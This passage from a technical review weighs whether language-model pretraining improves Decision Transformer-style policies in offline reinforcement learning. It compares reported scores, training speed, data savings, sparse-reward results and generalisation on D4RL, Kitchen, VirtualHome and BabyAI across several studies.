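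The choice of checkpoint greatly affects the scores. Over all 12 datasets, the Decision Transformer averaged 82.0 at its best evaluation and 67.7 at the end of training. This gap of 14.3 points is more than six times the gain from pretraining. On Hopper's medium-replay data, the gap was 31 points.

Part of the difference is real decline during training, and part is luck. A policy's measured score varies from one evaluation to the next, and picking the highest one picks out lucky evaluations. If a policy's true score stays at μ and each of 20 evaluations has independent, bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ, the best of them will on average be

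$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of 20}] \approx \mu + 1.87\,\sigma$$

With a σ of 5, the best evaluation overstates the policy's performance by about nine points, and with a σ of 10, by about 19. Best scores therefore favor erratic policies, and a purely offline learner cannot obtain such scores.

In the re-run, pretraining added 2.2 points over the 12 datasets at the end of training but only 0.8 at the best evaluation, which suggests that early stopping does not explain the larger original gain. The gain was larger at the end because the Wikipedia network's score fell slightly less after its peak. Pretraining may help partly by making training steadier rather than by producing a better policy at the peak, although a difference this small is weak evidence for that.

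The number of seeds matters more. With the run-to-run variation that Wang and colleagues measured, a comparison based on three seeds and nine datasets has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the original gain of 3.6 and the repeated gain of about 1 differ by roughly two standard errors. Chance could produce a gap that large, but not often. Tuning may also have contributed. Reid and colleagues' recipe has extra loss weights, which the Decision Transformer lacks, and their values differed between experiments. If Reid and colleagues chose the values that scored best, the pretrained networks had an advantage unrelated to text.

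### Does training really go faster?

Wang and colleagues measured speed by counting the updates each network needed to reach 90% of the Decision Transformer's final score. The Decision Transformer needed 14,100 on average and the Wikipedia network needed 13,200, about 6% fewer. The Wikipedia network was faster on six datasets and slower on the other six, including all three for the Walker2d robot. Reid and colleagues had reported that pretraining cut Walker2d training time from more than three hours to 43 minutes.

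The two studies measure speed at different parts of the learning curve. Reid and colleagues count a run as converged when it comes within two points of the best score, which is near the top of the curve. Wang and colleagues use a much lower threshold, which averaged about 61 points when the best evaluations averaged 82. A pretrained network could reach 61 no sooner than one without pretraining and still gain the last few points much faster. But Reid and colleagues' result is fragile, because their threshold is so close to the top that one lucky evaluation can determine when a run counts as converged.

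In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the Decision Transformer past 100,000 updates. It averaged 69.1 after 120,000 updates and 70.7 after 180,000, compared with the Wikipedia network's 69.9 after 100,000. If its score rose linearly between those two points, the Decision Transformer would reach 69.9 at about 150,000 updates. By that rough estimate, it needs one and a half times as many updates as the pretrained network, rather than three to six times as many.

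The Decision Transformer was still improving when the main comparison ended, and some of the Wikipedia-pretrained network's 2.2-point lead was only a head start. The pretrained network might have improved with longer training too, but its training stopped after 80,000 pretraining updates and 100,000 fine-tuning updates.

Fewer updates do not necessarily mean less training time either. On the medium-expert datasets, 100,000 updates took an average of 2 hours and 12 minutes for the Decision Transformer and 3 hours and 43 minutes for the Wikipedia network on the same type of graphics processor. Most of the slowdown seems to come from the extra losses in Reid and colleagues' recipe. Wang and colleagues pretrained a network on random symbols and then trained it without those losses, and it took only 15 minutes longer than the Decision Transformer. At these speeds, the Decision Transformer would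 reach the 90% threshold in about 19 minutes and the Wikipedia network in about 29. The Decision Transformer would catch up with the Wikipedia network at 150,000 updates, after about 3 hours and 18 minutes, which is still less time than the Wikipedia network takes for 100,000.

These times leave out pretraining, which took Wang and colleagues 16 hours and 45 minutes on two processors. Even with pretraining left out, the larger experiment did not reproduce the speed-up of three to six times, whether measured in updates or hours.

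### Larger networks

The other argument for pretraining came from Reid and colleagues, who found that larger networks tended to score lower than smaller ones when trained from scratch, but higher when pretrained. If that held generally, control tasks could benefit from the large networks that have done so well on text.

A large network starting from random weights would plausibly perform poorly with this amount of data. Hopper's medium dataset has a million steps with three action values each, or three million numbers to predict. The largest network tested had 84 million weights, or 28 for every number. A network that large can fit the recorded actions almost perfectly without learning much that helps in new states. Another possible explanation is that the large networks were poorly tuned. Training settings that suit a network with fewer than a million weights often suit a much larger one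 badly, and a pretrained network may be less sensitive to them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and if the second is correct, better tuning would remove much of the benefit of pretraining.

The evidence that pretrained networks improve with size is also weak. GPT-2 scored only 1.8 points higher than ChibiT, though its transformer blocks have about 140 times as many weights. OpenAI also trained GPT-2 on a far larger and more varied collection of text, so size was not the only difference.

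In the original experiments, GPT-2 scored 5.4 points higher than the small Decision Transformer trained from scratch. But when Shi and colleagues re-ran full fine-tuning with three seeds, GPT-2 scored below the Decision Transformer on seven of nine tasks with full datasets.

| Full dataset | Decision Transformer | GPT-2, all weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 402.8 | 129.0 |
| Qbert | 28.9 | 7.6 |
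| Pong | 116.1 | 98.1 |
| Kitchen, partial | 33.8 | 20.4 |
| Kitchen, complete | 52.8 | 21.7 |
| Reacher2d | 22.8 | 29.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.6 | 41.9 |
| Walker2d, medium | 70.2 | 67.4 |

The average over the three Atari games fell from 182.6 to 78.2, but nearly 90% of that drop comes from Breakout. Breakout scores vary widely, with standard deviations of 148 for the Decision Transformer and 106 for GPT-2. The result on the complete Kitchen data is much more reliable, because the difference of 31 points is several times the spread between runs.

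These Atari results contradict the original ones, in which pretraining did no harm. Several differences between the experiments might explain this. Shi and colleagues used a different collection of recorded games and did not stop training early. They were also testing another group's method as a baseline, and researchers seldom tune a baseline as carefully as their own method. The table still shows that the benefit is not robust, since a competent group applied the method to new data and mostly got worse results than without pretraining. Given the differences between the experiments, it does not prove that pretraining harms Atari policies.

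On the three locomotion robots, fine-tuned GPT-2 averaged 61.6 against the Decision Transformer's 57.9, but the whole gain came from Hopper. Its lead on Hopper's medium dataset was 14.5 points, the same as ChibiT's in the original experiment. Using a network of ChibiT's size, Wang and colleagues found a lead on that dataset of only 0.2 points at the end of training and 2.1 at the best evaluation. GPT-2's greater capacity might explain the lead Shi and colleagues found, but it can't explain ChibiT's. Wang and colleagues used 20 seeds, so their result is the better estimate for a small network.

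### More recent tests

By 2026 researchers were repeating the comparison with much larger language models. In *DecisionLLM*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned every weight of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to steer a ball through a small D4RL maze. The agent receives the ball's position and velocity as four numbers and earns a reward only near the goal. They trained one model from its pretrained weights and an identical one from random weights, with the same data and settings. The pretrained model earned higher returns and converged more steadily.

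Their input also includes a written description of the maze task, but the description is the same in every run and at every step. It doesn't indicate which way to push the ball, so the model with random weights loses no information by being unable to interpret it. The experiment is therefore close to a wordless test, and its result supports Reid and colleagues.

Using identical settings for both models weakens the comparison, however. Both trained for five passes over the data with a learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, of 0.00001. That is normal for adjusting a pretrained model but very low for training from random weights. Wang and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for their Decision Transformers. The randomly initialised model may not have had time to learn. Lv and colleagues also report the peak score from each training run, and they made this comparison on only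 one maze.

The comparison with a small network is more informative about the practical benefit. A Decision Transformer with 720,000 weights scored 63.8 on the standard dataset and 109.9 on the expanded dataset used for the language models. The language models scored 130.9 with half a billion weights, 145.2 with 1.5 billion and 142.3 with three billion. Most of the difference between 63.8 and 142.3 therefore came from better data. On the same data, the language models still had a large lead of 21 to 35 points, but that lead combines the effects of size, pretraining and a different input format.

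On the same locomotion data, changes to the learning method have produced much larger gains than pretraining. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, *Conservative Q-Learning*, an older offline method that estimates the future reward of each action, averaged 78.0 at the end of training. That was eight points above the Wikipedia network, although Conservative Q-Learning received ten times as many updates. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) reports that adding a critic, a second network that estimates how good each action is, raised the Decision Transformer's score on Hopper's medium dataset from 67.6 to 96.8. The critic added an average of 12.5 points across the medium datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, without any text.

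## How much task data is saved, and does it matter when rewards are rare?

Most of the scores reported so far for wordless tasks come from whole datasets, usually of a hundred thousand steps or more. Testing whether pretraining saves data requires training the same networks on several dataset sizes. Shi and colleagues did this with LaMo, their recipe of frozen GPT-2 blocks, LoRA and new input networks. They drew recorded runs at random from D4RL's medium datasets to make subsets of 0.5%, 1% and 10%, and trained every method with three seeds. The smallest subset has about 5,000 steps, or five full-length runs for HalfCheetah.

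### Scores on fractions of the data

They compared LaMo with the Decision Transformer (DT), with Reid and colleagues' approach of fine-tuning every weight of GPT-2, and with several methods that use no transformer. The two that matter most here are Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a value-based method that chooses actions by their estimated future reward, and behaviour cloning, which is plain imitation and ignores rewards.

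| Robot | Share of data | LaMo | DT | GPT-2, all weights fine-tuned | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.5% | 57.0 | 35.8 | 49.9 | 37.9 | 47.0 |
| | 1% | 52.0 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 50.0 |
| | 10% | 73.7 | 57.3 | 67.3 | 59.8 | 44.4 |
| | 100% | 74.1 | 60.9 | 75.4 | 61.6 | 47.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5% | 39.0 | 22.4 | 37.6 | 40.5 | 34.8 |
| | 1% | 40.6 | 29.6 | 38.4 | 41.9 | 37.2 |
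| | 10% | 42.1 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| | 100% | 42.5 | 42.6 | 41.9 | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| Walker2d | 0.5% | 66.9 | 16.7 | 46.5 | 51.9 | 24.0 |
| | 1% | 74.5 | 38.9 | 60.2 | 69.7 | 65.3 |
| | 10% | 70.4 | 70.2 | 72.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| | 100% | 73.3 | 70.2 | 67.4 | 81.1 | 57.5 |

Over the nine reduced datasets, LaMo averaged 57.4, full fine-tuning 51.4, CQL 51.3 and the DT 39.4. With all the data, LaMo's lead over the DT was only 5.4 points, and CQL came within 0.2 points of LaMo on average. All three value-based methods in the comparison, including CQL, beat LaMo on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

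The DT is a weak baseline when data are scarce. Behaviour cloning, which doesn't use rewards, averaged 45.7 on the reduced datasets, six points above the DT. This DT was also unusually large, with 7.3 million trainable weights, twice as many as LaMo and about ten times as many as the usual DT for these robots. Shi and colleagues tuned its learning rate and weight decay, but a smaller network might have overfitted less on 5,000 steps.

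### From scores to a data-saving factor

On Hopper, LaMo scored 57.0 with 0.5% of the data and the DT scored 57.3 with 10%, so the DT needed about 20 times as much data to do as well. On HalfCheetah, LaMo scored 40.6 with 1% and the DT scored 41.7 with 10%, so the DT needed just under 10 times as much.

Other scores don't line up so neatly, so the rival's data requirement has to come from an estimate between two dataset sizes. If its score rises steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data, then

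$$D(s) \approx D_1 \left(\frac{D_2}{D_1}\right)^{\frac{s - s_1}{s_2 - s_1}}$$

where the rival scored s₁ with D₁ of the data and s₂ with D₂. On Walker2d, LaMo scored 66.9 with 0.5%. The DT scored 38.9 with 1% and 70.2 with 10%, so it would reach 66.9 with about 7.8%, and the factor is about 16.

The same calculation works for other rivals. One of them is Shi and colleagues' control, the version of LaMo with random frozen blocks.

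| Data-saving factor at the score LaMo reached with 0.5% of the data | Against the DT | Against CQL | Against LaMo with random frozen blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | Below 1 | About 1 |
| Walker2d | 16 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Compared with CQL, LaMo's data saving nearly disappears on two of the three robots. CQL scored 69.7 on Walker2d with 1% of the data, and LaMo reached a similar score with a little over half as much. On HalfCheetah, LaMo needed 1% of the data to match CQL's score with 0.5%.

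Even the large factors are uncertain. LaMo scored lower on Hopper with 1% of the data than with 0.5%, and starting from its 1% score reduces the factor against the DT from 19 to 4.5. LaMo's Hopper scores at these two sizes varied by five to seven points between seeds, and with so few recorded runs, the scores may depend heavily on which runs are in the subset. With only three seeds, the factor against the DT can't be stated much more precisely than "roughly 5 to 20".

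### How much of the saving needs pretraining?

Averaged over all dataset sizes, only about a third of LaMo's lead over the DT on locomotion tasks depends on pretraining, and the rest comes from other parts of the method. Breaking down the lead by dataset size makes pretraining look less useful when data are scarce than this average suggests.

| Share of data, average of three robots | DT | LaMo with random frozen blocks | LaMo | Gain without pretraining | Further gain from pretraining |
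|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25.0 | 46.6 | 54.3 | 21.6 | 7.7 |
| 1% | 36.8 | 53.6 | 55.7 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 56.4 | 56.7 | 62.1 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| 100% | 57.9 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 1.1 | 4.3 |

LaMo's lead over the DT grows from about five points with all the data to 29 with 0.5% of it. Nearly all of that growth comes from parts of LaMo other than pretraining, which contributes two to eight points with no steady trend. The lead most likely grows because freezing the blocks limits overfitting, which matters most when there is little data, and does so just as well with random weights. Shi and colleagues call the effectiveness of frozen random weights surprising.

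Hopper is the exception. With 10% of the data, LaMo scored 73.7 and the random version 57.7, a difference several times larger than chance would explain with three seeds. The random version reached only 64.5 with the whole dataset, so pretraining reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 10. On HalfCheetah, the two versions scored within a point of each other at every dataset size. On Walker2d, pretraining added ten points with 0.5% of the data but almost nothing with 1% or 10%.

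Hernandez and colleagues found that, for networks trained on English and then on code, the equivalent factor fell steadily as the amount of code grew. In Hopper, the factor against the random version drops from 17 with 0.5% of the data to about 3 with 1%, then rises to more than 10 with 10%. Noise probably explains much of this variation, but the results still give little basis for predicting the factor at other dataset sizes.

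Shi and colleagues also tested small datasets from other tasks, without the random control. On Ant, LaMo scored 90.2 with 0.5% of the data and the DT scored 87.2 with 10%, so LaMo reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 20. On Pong, the factor was just under 10, since LaMo scored 114.8 with a tenth of the data and the DT scored 116.1 with all of it. On Qbert, another Atari game, LaMo scored more than twice as high with a tenth of the data as the DT did with the whole dataset. On Breakout, the factor was only about 2, and LaMo's score of 136.9 had a standard deviation of 91 points between runs.

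The medium-replay datasets contain much weaker play and are a harder test. With 1% of each dataset, LaMo averaged 24.0 and the DT 17.2. *Implicit Q-Learning* (IQL), a value-based method that avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the data, averaged 21.4. On Hopper, where pretraining had helped most on the medium data, LaMo scored 29.4 and the DT 29.3. The benefit of GPT-2's weights on Hopper seems to depend on the quality of the recorded behaviour, or at least disappears when the dataset is this small and poor.

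### Kitchen and Reacher2d

In all the locomotion datasets, the robot gets a reward at every step. Shi and colleagues also tested two tasks with sparse rewards, Kitchen and Reacher2d. In Kitchen, the robot earns one point for each of four objects in its correct position. A total of 4 points counts as a score of 100, so a score of 50 means two objects per run. The Reacher2d dataset comes from a policy that averaged 36.0 over 50 episodes.

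| Average normalised score | Full data, 3 datasets | Reduced data, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| LaMo | 47.9 | 31.1 |
| LaMo with random frozen blocks | 41.2 | 26.8 |
| DT | 36.5 | 16.7 |
| IQL | 35.4 | 17.7 |
| GPT-2, all weights fine-tuned | 23.8 | 17.9 |
| CQL | 10.6 | 11.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.0 | 3.9 |

The factor by which LaMo reduces the data needed to match the DT also varies widely here. On Kitchen's partial dataset, in which only some runs solve the whole task, LaMo scored 35.1 with a tenth of the data, while the DT scored 33.8 with all of it, a factor of more than 10. On the complete dataset, LaMo scored 50.6 with half the data, while the DT scored 52.8 with all of it, a factor just under 2. The random version scored 56.8 with half the data, higher than both.

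Pretraining added 6.7 points on the full datasets and 4.3 on the reduced ones, so, as with locomotion, it did not add more when data were scarce. It also did not clearly help more when rewards were rare. Across all dataset sizes, it added 5.1 points on these two tasks and 4.8 on the three locomotion robots. The gain on the sparse-reward tasks is larger relative to their lower scores, but those tasks also differ from locomotion in their goals, dataset sizes and the skill of the recorded behaviour, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of rare rewards.

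LaMo's lead in Kitchen also depends on which checkpoints are scored. When Shi and colleagues used the three best checkpoints of each run instead of the end of training, LaMo's lead over the DT on the two full Kitchen datasets fell from 12.1 points to 4.7, and the DT scored higher on the partial one, 59.8 to 56.4. LaMo also had a small tuning advantage, because the researchers switched it to the larger GPT-2 medium on two Kitchen datasets after finding that it did better there.

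The same rescoring raises CQL's average on the two full Kitchen datasets from 0.1 to 44.1. CQL had learned something useful from the rare rewards and then lost it by overfitting, at every learning rate Shi and colleagues tried. Behaviour cloning rises from about 0.6 to 33.8, and it cannot have suffered from rare rewards because it never uses them. Much of the collapse in Kitchen therefore comes from long training on a narrow dataset, and LaMo's resistance to that collapse is a different advantage from coping with rare rewards.

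### Why rare rewards hurt value-based methods

There is still a real reason to expect value-based methods to struggle. They learn a function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, by repeatedly moving each estimate toward the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps and gives a reward only at the end. At first, the update improves only the estimate for the last step. The estimate for the step before it can improve only after that, and so on back to the start. Each estimate also inherits the errors of the next one. With a typical discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end is discounted to about 0.00004 at the first step, which those errors can easily obscure.

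The DT avoids this chain because its training data already contain the sum of future rewards at every step. The four-step run in the earlier example has returns-to-go of 3, 3, 3 and 2. If its whole reward of 3 arrives at the last step instead, only the last label changes, from 2 to 3. The network still receives a label at the first step that marks the run as good.

Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this change. They took nine locomotion datasets from D4RL, kept all the states and actions, and moved each run's total reward to its last step. CQL's average score fell from 83.6 to 40.8, while the DT's fell only from 77.5 to 76.6. None of the networks were pretrained, so the DT's robustness comes from how it uses rewards, not from language pretraining.

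The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of delay, though. After the change, the final reward depends on everything that happened in the run, while CQL's update assumes that the current state and action are enough to predict it. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their results on Robomimic, a set of robot-arm tasks, also suggest that rare rewards are not always the reason CQL does poorly. On two tasks with machine-generated data, CQL succeeded in 35% of trials with frequent rewards and 30% with rare ones, while the DT succeeded in about 90% and 88%.

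When rewards are frequent, the DT needs more data than CQL. Bhargava and colleagues sorted the runs by total reward and trained on the best 5%, 20% and so on. CQL reached its highest score with about 5% of the data, and the DT needed about 20%. But when rewards came only at the end, the DT learned from far fewer good runs than CQL did. So some of LaMo's large data savings on locomotion come from starting with a method that needs a lot of data, and switching to CQL would give part of the same savings without a language model.

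In a later reply, *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) question whether even the sparse-reward advantage needs a transformer. They repeated the experiment with a simpler method, filtered behaviour cloning, which kept only the top 10% of runs by total reward and trained a small ordinary network to imitate them. It averaged 78.2 on the nine datasets with delayed rewards, compared with 75.4 for the DT, and scored higher on seven of them. It also used about half as many weights and trained about three times as fast.

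The difference of 2.8 points is small compared with the variation between runs, so it is safer to treat the two methods as tied. Even a tie counts against the DT. Omori and colleagues argue that when reward comes only at the end, the return-to-go does little more than mark which trajectories were good, and a filter can do that directly. They also trained a DT on the filtered data, and it did slightly worse, at 72.9.

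Filtering cannot fully explain the Kitchen results. Every run in the complete dataset performs all the required tasks, so with no failures to discard, filtered imitation would be much the same as ordinary imitation. On this dataset, behaviour cloning averaged 33.8 over its best checkpoints, against 60.6 for the DT and 73.3 for LaMo. The DT uses the last 20 steps rather than the current state alone, which may help it continue a demonstration. That benefit would come from modelling sequences, which the DT does without pretraining.

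On the three full sparse-reward datasets, LaMo leads CQL by 37 points. The DT accounts for 26 of those points, LaMo's other changes to the network add about five, and pretraining adds the last seven. The clearest test of whether pretraining helps more when rewards are rare would be to move the rewards in the locomotion datasets to the last step and compare LaMo with its random version before and after the change. Shi and colleagues didn't run that test.

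### Tests from 2026

More recent work uses larger language models but doesn't measure the data saved any more cleanly. In the maze experiment described earlier, where the agent earns a reward only near the goal, Lv and colleagues found that models performed better with pretrained weights than with random ones. They also say that their models need only a small part of the available data. The models trained on at least 130,000 samples, each a window of 20 consecutive steps, so the smallest training set contained up to 2.6 million steps, counting repeats where windows overlapped. For the main results, Lv and colleagues drew these windows from a pool of 10 million steps that they had collected to expand the original dataset of one million.

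Lv and colleagues also removed every run with a total reward below 0.5 before cutting the windows, much as Omori and colleagues did. On windows from the original million steps, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights beat the DT, but the 3-billion-weight model did poorly. Its performance recovered when they gave it more data. They conclude that large models need enough data to show their full capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that a bigger pretrained network will need fewer examples.

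The second test is closer to a small-data experiment, since it uses a limited benchmark dataset without expanding it. The benchmark, AuctionNet, simulates advertisers bidding for online advertising space. The three-billion-weight model scored 0.398, IQL 0.388, behaviour cloning 0.385 and the DT 0.313. The gain over the DT is large, but the gain over behaviour cloning is 0.013, and the test didn't include a version of the model with random weights for comparison.

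*Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* tests much smaller subsets. Its system, LaMA-DT, learns one policy for 30 worded tasks, which are Meta-World tasks with written descriptions. When the data came mostly from experts, LaMA-DT succeeded 38.4% of the time with 1% of the data, or about 10,000 steps per task. HarmoDT, a multi-task DT without a language model, succeeded 36.1% of the time with 5% of the data and 46.8% with 10%. By the same interpolation as before, the data-saving factor is about 6. When half the data came from weaker policies, LaMA-DT's success rate with 1% of the data fell to 15.7%, and the data-saving factor fell to about 1.5.

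These factors include the benefit of the extra trajectories that the language model generates, so they don't measure how much data the pretrained weights save by themselves. The system relies heavily on learning to generate trajectories. With the full mixed-quality datasets, LaMA-DT succeeded 69.8% of the time on the 30 tasks, compared with 63.4% for HarmoDT. Without the three training objectives that teach the language model to fill in, continue and reconstruct trajectories, LaMA-DT's success rate fell to 50.2%, well below HarmoDT's.

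## Does it help with tasks unlike those in training?

A policy that learns 30 tasks from small datasets has still trained on all 30. Pretraining would be more valuable if it also helped with tasks for which the agent has only a few steps of recorded behaviour, or none.

### What can be new about a task

A task consists of possible states S, possible actions A, a rule P for how actions change the state, a reward r and a distribution d₀ of starting situations:

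$$M = (S, A, P, r, d_0)$$

Most experiments on unseen tasks change one of d₀, r and P. They keep S and A fixed because a network's input and output layers have fixed sizes. A new scene changes d₀, as when the apples start in the dishwasher. A new reward changes r, as when the same robot has to run at a different speed. New dynamics change P, as when a robot's leg is made heavier. A new combination of known goals, such as putting a plate in the fridge, also changes r, but each part of the combination is familiar.

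The size of the change in task matters as much as the kind of change. In Ant-dir, a common test, a four-legged robot has to run in a given direction. Yang and Xu trained on 45 randomly chosen directions and tested on five others. On average, a new direction would be only four degrees from the nearest training direction, so a policy that ran in that training direction instead would do almost as well.

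The agent also has to find out what the new task is before it can do it. The experimenter can describe the task in words, show a short recording of it, or leave the agent to work it out from rewards. Language pretraining might help the agent identify the task, choose actions once it has identified it, or both.

### Household goals in new combinations

Li and colleagues ran the best-known test of new combinations. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to imitate 20,000 demonstrations in VirtualHome, the simulated household. A planning program produced the demonstrations using information hidden from the agent, such as the effects of every action. The policy received the goal and past actions in English, plus one vector for each visible object. Small input layers built each vector from the object's name, condition (such as "open" or "clean") and position. The policy averaged its output vectors and used the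 result to predict a verb and an object, such as "grab" and "apple".

Li and colleagues tested each policy on 500 familiar tasks, 500 with objects in random places and 500 novel ones. Tasks in the first two groups had two to ten goals, drawn from 37 types such as "apple in fridge". The novel tasks had two to eight goals, drawn from 22 other types. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed every goal within 70 steps.

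The pretrained policy succeeded on 58.2% of novel tasks, compared with 47.0% for the policy that started from random weights. With 500 tasks each, this 11.2-point lead has a standard error of about three points, so chance in the choice of test tasks probably doesn't explain it. The standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, which could be larger. On familiar tasks, the two success rates are too close to show which policy is better.

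The scoring rule magnifies small differences in skill. If a task has n goals and the agent completes each one independently with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{\,n}$$

For a task with five goals, success rates of 47.0% and 58.2% would correspond to about 86% and 90% per goal if the goals were independent. They are not really independent, but the calculation shows that an 11-point gain on whole tasks can come from a modest improvement on each goal.

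Li and colleagues measured their headline gain of 43.6% against ordinary feed-forward networks and an LSTM, an older kind of network for sequences. If that gain is in percentage points, like the 11.2-point gain from pretraining, the best of these older networks succeeded on 14.6% of novel tasks. Switching to a transformer with random starting weights would then account for 32.4 of the 43.6 points, and pretraining it on text for the other 11.2.

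In the novel scenes, the pretrained policy again beat the other architectures, though by less than on novel tasks. Li and colleagues compared pretrained and random starting weights only on the familiar and novel tasks, so their results don't show whether pretraining on text helped in the novel scenes. That comparison would be useful because knowledge from text seems likely to matter in new scenes, and it could also do harm. For example, text suggests that apples are in the kitchen, which could mislead an agent when they are in the bathroom.

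### Words, codes and averages

Li and colleagues considered three reasons why their policy might do well on new combinations. The cause might be that the inputs resemble language GPT-2 already knew, that the inputs are sequences, or that the pretrained weights are a good starting point for sequences of any kind. They tested the last two by changing one aspect of the full system at a time.

| Success rate, % | Familiar tasks | Novel tasks |
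|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, all weights fine-tuned | 87.6 | 58.2 |
| Random starting weights | 90.8 | 47.0 |
| Pretrained, transformer weights frozen | 51.2 | 17.0 |
| Pretrained, non-sequential inputs | 74.0 | 2.0 |

The non-sequential version averaged all the goal vectors into one, all the past actions into another, and all the visible objects into a third, so the network received three vectors in place of a long sequence. Success on novel tasks fell almost to zero. Averaging discards the order of the words and also the information about which object goes where. "Plate in the fridge, apple on the table" and "apple in the fridge, plate on the table" contain the same words, so the averages of their word vectors are identical. The agent can often guess the right pairs on familiar tasks because it has practised them, but novel tasks are designed to make that guess wrong. The result shows that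 the policy needs information about which object belongs with which place, and a sequence is one way to provide it.

Freezing the transformer's weights also hurt performance, as it did on the wordless tasks. GPT-2's features needed further training before they were much use for household tasks, even with English inputs.

Li and colleagues tested whether the inputs had to be language by replacing the words with arbitrary codes in two ways. In the index version, every word became a number, so "grab apple" turned into "5 3", and the network learned a vector for each number from scratch. In the scrambled version, they kept GPT-2's word vectors but swapped every word for another one at random, so a goal about a fork on a table became "brought wise character trees fine yet". They trained each version on different numbers of demonstrations and tested it on the novel tasks.

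| Demonstrations | English | Index numbers | Scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| 500 | 22.2 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| 1,000 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 27.0 |
| 5,000 | 46.0 | 45.5 | 47.2 |
| 10,000 | 58.2 | 54.6 | 55.8 |
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 58.8 |

With all 20,000 demonstrations, the three versions performed almost equally well. The version with scrambled words succeeded on 58.8% of the novel tasks, nearly 12 points above the network with random starting weights, even though that network received proper English. If pretraining helped because GPT-2 had learned from text that food goes into fridges, scrambling the words should have removed the benefit.

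English saved some data. The English version scored 22.2% with 500 demonstrations, and by interpolation the index version would need about 2.5 times as many (about 1,230) to match that. The scrambled version would need only about 1.3 times as many, and with 1,000 demonstrations there was no saving. The gap of about four points at 500 demonstrations is not much larger than its standard error of two and a half. Meaningful words probably help a little when demonstrations are few, but the evidence is weak.

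The codes were arbitrary but consistent. "Apple" had the same number in the goal, the list of visible objects and the record of past actions, and the order of the words stayed the same. A network could therefore still match the object named in the goal with the object in view, and learn what each code stands for from 20,000 demonstrations. GPT-2 may contribute an ability to do this kind of matching, rather than facts about kitchens.

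Li and colleagues did not train the randomly initialized network on fewer than 20,000 demonstrations or on the coded inputs. The table therefore shows how much less data the same pretrained network needs with English inputs than with coded ones. How much pretraining reduces the data needed for novel household tasks remains unknown.

Some of the remaining failures look like failures of language. In one, the goal was to put salmon in the fridge, but the agent put cutlets there. In others, it never found the object, or found it and did nothing with it.

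### Fewer demonstrations in BabyAI

Li and colleagues also tested their approach on four levels of BabyAI, the grid world with written instructions. The test episodes have new room layouts and goals but come from the same level as the training episodes, so they differ less from training than the new goal types in VirtualHome do. Li and colleagues turned the grid into text by describing each of its 49 cells in a phrase such as "purple ball" or "grey wall". In another version, the same pretrained network received the grid through convolutional layers, a standard way to process images, while the instruction stayed in words. They compared their approach with the improved BabyAI agent from Hui and colleagues.

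| Level | Agent | 100 demonstrations | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | BabyAI agent | 81.0 | 96.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| | GPT-2, text grid | 93.9 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | GPT-2, convolutional grid | 92.5 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Go to a named object | BabyAI agent | 55.9 | 84.3 | 98.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| | GPT-2, text grid | 64.6 | 97.9 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
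| | GPT-2, convolutional grid | 69.5 | 86.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Pick up an object by location | BabyAI agent | 28.0 | 58.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 | 99.8 |
| | GPT-2, text grid | 28.7 | 73.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| | GPT-2, convolutional grid | 25.0 | 58.8 | 95.1 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Put one object next to another | BabyAI agent | 14.3 | 16.8 | 43.4 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| | GPT-2, text grid | 11.1 | 93.0 | 93.2 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
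| | GPT-2, convolutional grid | 17.9 | 53.6 | 91.3 | 97.7 | 99.5 |

With 10,000 demonstrations, all three agents solve nearly all the tasks. With 500, they differ most at putting one object next to another, where GPT-2 with a text grid succeeded 93.0% of the time and the BabyAI agent 16.8%. By interpolation, the BabyAI agent would need about 8,200 demonstrations to reach 93.0%, or about 16 times as many as GPT-2. By the same calculation, it would need only 1.9 times as many to match GPT-2 at going to a named object, and 1.4 times as many at picking up an object by location.

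These factors come from comparing two different agents, and no version of the GPT-2 agent started from random weights, so they don't isolate the effect of pretraining. The convolutional version of the GPT-2 agent also had the pretrained weights, but on two of the four levels it did only about as well with 500 demonstrations as the BabyAI agent (86.0% against 84.3%, and 58.8% against 58.0%). On those levels, nearly all of the text version's advantage came from describing the grid in words.

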